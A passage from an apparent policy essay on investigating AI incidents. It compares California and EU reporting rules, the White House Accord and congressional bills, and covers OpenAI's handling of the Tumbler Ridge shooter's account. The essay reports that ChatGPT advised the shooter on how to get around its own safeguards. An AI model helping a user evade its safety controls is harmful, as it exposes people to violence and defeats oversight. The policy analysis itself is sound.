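California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This high threshold helps explain why state officials thought the Hugging Face hack fell below it. The report can also be brief. The company gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, states whether it involved internal use of the model and adds "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

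The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the inputs and outputs involved, and any safeguards that failed. Companies that follow the code must update their reports at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the company still writes the reports, which go to officials.

The EU has a power that neither American state's law provides. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help. It could therefore order something close to an outside investigation, but nothing obliges it to do so after an incident.

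### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026. Its commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the same January date.

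These auditors will not fill the gap left by the incident laws, because each company will hire its own. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments includes publishing their findings or investigating an incident.

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would go further, none of which is law. The descriptions here come mainly from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

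- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. In September Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that it would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators and that OpenAI supported it. Trahan has since revised the bill.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
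- **The SAFE AI Act** is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators could start work after an incident as quickly as METR's embedded staff, without the company's invitation. But these proposals are mainly about testing models and controlling their release. A law could also have the same evaluators investigate incidents, but it would need to explicitly give them that job and the powers to preserve evidence and question staff.

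Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a duty to fix problems and a clear division of responsibility. The railways' 50 years of delay support her case for a duty to fix problems.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

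OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. Some employees considered alerting Canadian police, according to *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026). The company decided against it because it had found no "credible and imminent planning", its policy chief later wrote to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named her.

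Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to explain its safety procedures and its threshold for calling the police. O'Leary conceded in reply that OpenAI would have reported the account under its revised rules. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed but got no answer, according to its article *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because an earlier change might have led OpenAI to look again at accounts it had already banned.

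According to CKOM, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in March to requests that the company report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, set up a direct contact with the federal police and review old cases under the new rules. Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model. By April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026).

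These were mostly promises about the future. The institute could learn from the protocols what staff were supposed to do, but it would need to read the messages and speak to the people involved to learn why they did not call the police in June 2025. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that accepting such pledges would make corporate self-regulation the norm. He called for Parliament to set the reporting threshold and for an independent body to assess flagged conversations.

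Officials who wanted evidence about past events had more trouble. British Columbia's privacy office asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, but the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to seek the review, but more than eight months after the shooting, an official with legal powers still did not have the information.

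Journalists got some of the conversations first. In September and November, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards. Survivors, families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in California. The company argued that the families' cases belonged in Canada and fought to keep the chat logs secret. On December 3 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal all the logs and ordered them released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

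The police are still investigating, and a coroner has announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI. The privacy office is examining how ChatGPT used personal data, including whether its responses could influence behaviour, and the California court has to decide whether OpenAI was negligent. A safety board could examine more broadly how the flagging system, the staff's decision and the chatbot's answers each contributed.

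Even so, the shooting would probably not trigger a report under SB 53, because it did not involve a stolen model or a loss of control and had fewer than 50 victims. An AI safety board that used California's threshold would therefore miss it.

### What official investigators would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. By law, the NTSB must explain to Congress why a report has taken more than two years. Canadian privacy regulators spent three years, from May 2023 to May 2026, on a joint investigation of ChatGPT, according to OIPC BC's *Newsroom*. METR and Redwood finished their Hugging Face report in four weeks. After two years, a company may have replaced the model several times and deleted the transcripts. A board can reduce the damage by publishing preliminary facts early, as the NTSB did in Tempe, and by immediately ordering the company to preserve evidence.

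Expertise is harder to get, because a government would have to compete with AI companies for the small pool of qualified investigators. The party system would partly solve this. A board could bring in OpenAI's engineers for their knowledge of the systems and METR's researchers for their experience with transcripts, then exclude both from the final analysis. The board would still need enough specialists of its own to notice when a company's explanation was wrong.

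Politicians can also interfere, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's fate shows most clearly, and a statute does not remove the danger. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term had ended. In September 2026, two weeks before he signed the accord, President Trump called fears of AI catastrophe "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An AI board might open few investigations under a hostile administration, or too many under a president who disliked a particular company. Fixed terms, members from both parties and a legal duty to investigate would help, though the first two did not protect Brown.

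Companies might also share less with government investigators. If the Hugging Face researchers had worked for the government, OpenAI might have called its lawyers instead of letting them into its offices. A subpoena can produce a document, but it is unlikely to get an engineer to volunteer a suspicion. Keeping the board's conclusions out of damages suits would make candour less risky, but families like those in Tumbler Ridge would then need another way to prove their case. They should at least keep access to the underlying facts, as families do after an air crash.

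These costs are a reason to save full investigations for serious incidents, but only a weak reason to have no official investigator. Without one, the company decides whether anyone investigates at all.

### Using both

A government could let reviewers commissioned by the company investigate first, then have a public board decide whether the incident needs a full investigation. The company would notify the board as soon as it discovered a serious incident and preserve the transcripts, internal messages and a working copy of each model involved. The commissioned reviewers could begin the same day and publish a first account within weeks.

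The first account would save the board time, but it could also lead investigators to adopt the company's version of events. A board should therefore collect its own evidence on any point that matters. NHTSA did this after the Cruise crash, but California's utilities commission did not.

It would also help if the terms of engagement let the commissioned reviewers give the board their notes, drafts and a list of questions they could not pursue. Some companies would then tell those reviewers less, so the board would need its own power to compel evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, the first question on the reviewers' list would have been why OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue in June.
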